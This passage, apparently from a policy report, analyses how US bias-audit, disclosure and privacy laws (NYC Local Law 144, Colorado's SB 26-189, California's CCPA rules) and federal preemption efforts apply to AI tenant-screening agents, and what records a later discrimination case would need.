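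| What to keep | Its use in a later case |
|---|---|
| Identifiers for the model, instructions and tools, with dates of use | Shows which version rejected the plaintiff |
| The landlord's criteria, cutoff and review procedure | Helps identify the challenged practice and who chose it |
| Test files, saved search results and the method of assigning race | Allows an expert to repeat the analysis |
| The decision from every run | Preserves the evidence if the model is no longer available |
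| Payment records and other support for each criterion | Bears on the landlord's justification |
| Every alternative tried, with its accuracy, gap and reason for rejection | Shows what the developer knew when it chose |

Records of individual decisions matter more for an agent than for an older scoring formula, because nobody can run the agent again once the company that built its language model withdraws the model.

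Colorado's law will require vendors to keep version identifiers, changelogs and notices of material updates for at least three years after creating them, which may be too short. Suppose a vendor releases a version in January 2027 and landlords use it until December 2029. An applicant rejected that month has until December 2031 to sue under the Fair Housing Act, but the vendor only has to keep the original release record until January 2030. The rule for landlords works better because their three years run from each decision. Neither rule mentions test results. A vendor should keep those too, for at least two years after the version's last decision.

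### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, the best-known law that requires a bias test, covers hiring and promotion but not tenant screening. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that employers who use automated tools for these decisions must have an independent auditor test the tools every year, and must also post the results and tell candidates about the tools. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex and race and divides each by the highest group's rate.

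The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool. A ratio of 0.95 is also no defense against a discrimination claim, which could concern a different job or a different version of the tool.

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one. These figures come from RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide by a company that sells compliance documents.

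The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. It is hard to tell from the outside whether such an employer is ignoring the law or doesn't use an AI tool.

### Colorado's AI Act and its replacement

Colorado came closer to requiring tests of tenant-screening agents. Its 2024 AI Act would have required reasonable care, risk-management programs and impact assessments starting June 30, 2026. But on May 14, the governor signed a replacement that dropped all three, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act, Publishes Draft Rules* (2026).

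The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers tools that materially influence decisions about leasing a home in Colorado, but it does not require anyone to measure selection rates. Vendors must tell landlords about a tool's intended uses, training data and known limitations, and explain how to monitor it. Landlords must disclose that they use the tool. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, they must describe the tool's role and explain how to correct wrong data and ask for a person to reconsider the decision.

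The duty to disclose known limitations could discourage testing. A vendor that has measured a 23-point gap with landlord B's settings arguably has to tell its customers, while a vendor that never tested has nothing to report.

Some tools may also fall outside the law. It exempts chatbots that only answer questions, if nobody markets or configures them for decisions about applicants and their terms of use forbid that use. A chatbot that turns people away before they apply would probably not qualify for this exemption. Another exemption, for fraud prevention, might cover a forgery checker like the one in the earlier example, but its wording is unclear.

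Complying with the new law is not a defense to a discrimination claim. When the claim is under Colorado law, courts will have to decide how much of the fault belongs to the vendor and how much to the landlord. The vendor is liable only if the landlord used the tool in a way the vendor intended, marketed or configured. The law also voids most contract terms that would make one pay for the other's discrimination.

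Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure rules, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for this work in the first year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time job.

The state's first draft of the detailed rules, Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), was stricter than the statute in one important way. A landlord who could not accurately explain the principal reasons for a tool's effect on a rejection would be in violation. This would be hard to meet with an agent built on a language model, because the landlord would have to check the agent's stated reasons before passing them on.

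The department issued a revised draft on October 6. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, still considered parts of it unworkable. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on the Chamber's behalf for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. The department had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. It had not yet issued the final rules when it held a hearing on October 26.

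### California's privacy rules

California regulates screening tools through its privacy law. A business must assess the risks before it processes personal information in a way that presents a significant risk to privacy, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Pivotal CCPA Regulations on AI, Cyber Audits and Risk Governance*. Such processing includes using automated technology for major decisions about housing, according to Mondaq's *CPPA Adopts ADMT, Cybersecurity and Risk Assessment Regulations*. The assessment does not appear to require a comparison of selection rates.

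The duty began on January 1, 2026, but businesses have until April 1, 2028 to send the regulator a summary and confirm that they did the work, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). An agent could go through several versions before the regulator sees anything about the first.

From January 1, 2027, California will also require businesses that use automated technology for major decisions to notify people in advance and usually to offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human reviewer. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) points out that these rules are narrower than Colorado's in two ways. They apply only to businesses that have more than about $28 million in annual revenue, handle data on at least 100,000 people or households, or make most of their money from selling or sharing data. And they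 apply only if the tool substantially replaces human decision-making.

A landlord can therefore avoid the rules by having staff make the final decision, but only if those staff understand the agent's output, analyze it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the result. Staff who approve every rejection without opening the file would not meet that standard.

A completed privacy assessment does not seem to provide a defense in a housing discrimination case. California's employment regulations give testing more weight. Since October 2025, they have treated anti-bias testing as relevant evidence, along with how recent the testing was and how the employer responded to the results. These regulations do not cover housing, but a court could reasonably look at a landlord's tests in the same way.

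### Federal attempts to override state laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

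On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that state laws like Colorado's AI Act are "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with federal regulation. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. The proposal matters less now that Colorado has repealed the act's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which the Justice Department had also challenged in court.

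Congress has the clearest power to override state laws but has not used it. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported on a draft that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. A later House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including third-party auditing. It would still allow generally applicable laws and rules for businesses that use AI. In November one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one.

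Under the original wording, a state could still require landlords to test their screening agents, but it might not be able to require this of vendors, depending on whether courts counted vendors as AI developers. Under Trahan's version, a state could probably require both to test. Ordinary housing discrimination law would still apply under either version.

### Whether required audits become a formality

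Critics can argue that a mandatory audit becomes a formality, because the employer pays the auditor and nobody has to act on the ratios the auditor calculates. An annual audit is also a poor fit for software that changes often. If a vendor updates its model every three months, three of the year's four versions will go into use without their own audit. New York's experience strengthens the objection, since many employers there may not even be complying with the audit requirement.

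But New York's record is partly a failure of enforcement. The Comptroller's staff found far more potential violations than the city did among the same companies, so a more careful regulator could have caught them. A published ratio also shows rejected applicants how outcomes differ between groups, which individual notices cannot do. Under Colorado's new law, 1,000 rejected renters could each receive an accurate explanation without learning how often the agent rejects people of their race. The August draft rules would let a landlord publish the share of people who received each of the agent's most common outputs, but would not require publication or a breakdown by race.

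A housing law could avoid some of New York's problems by making landlords register their screening agents, so that the regulator would know which landlords have to test. It could also require a new test after each material change instead of once a year, and require each test to use the landlord's actual settings.
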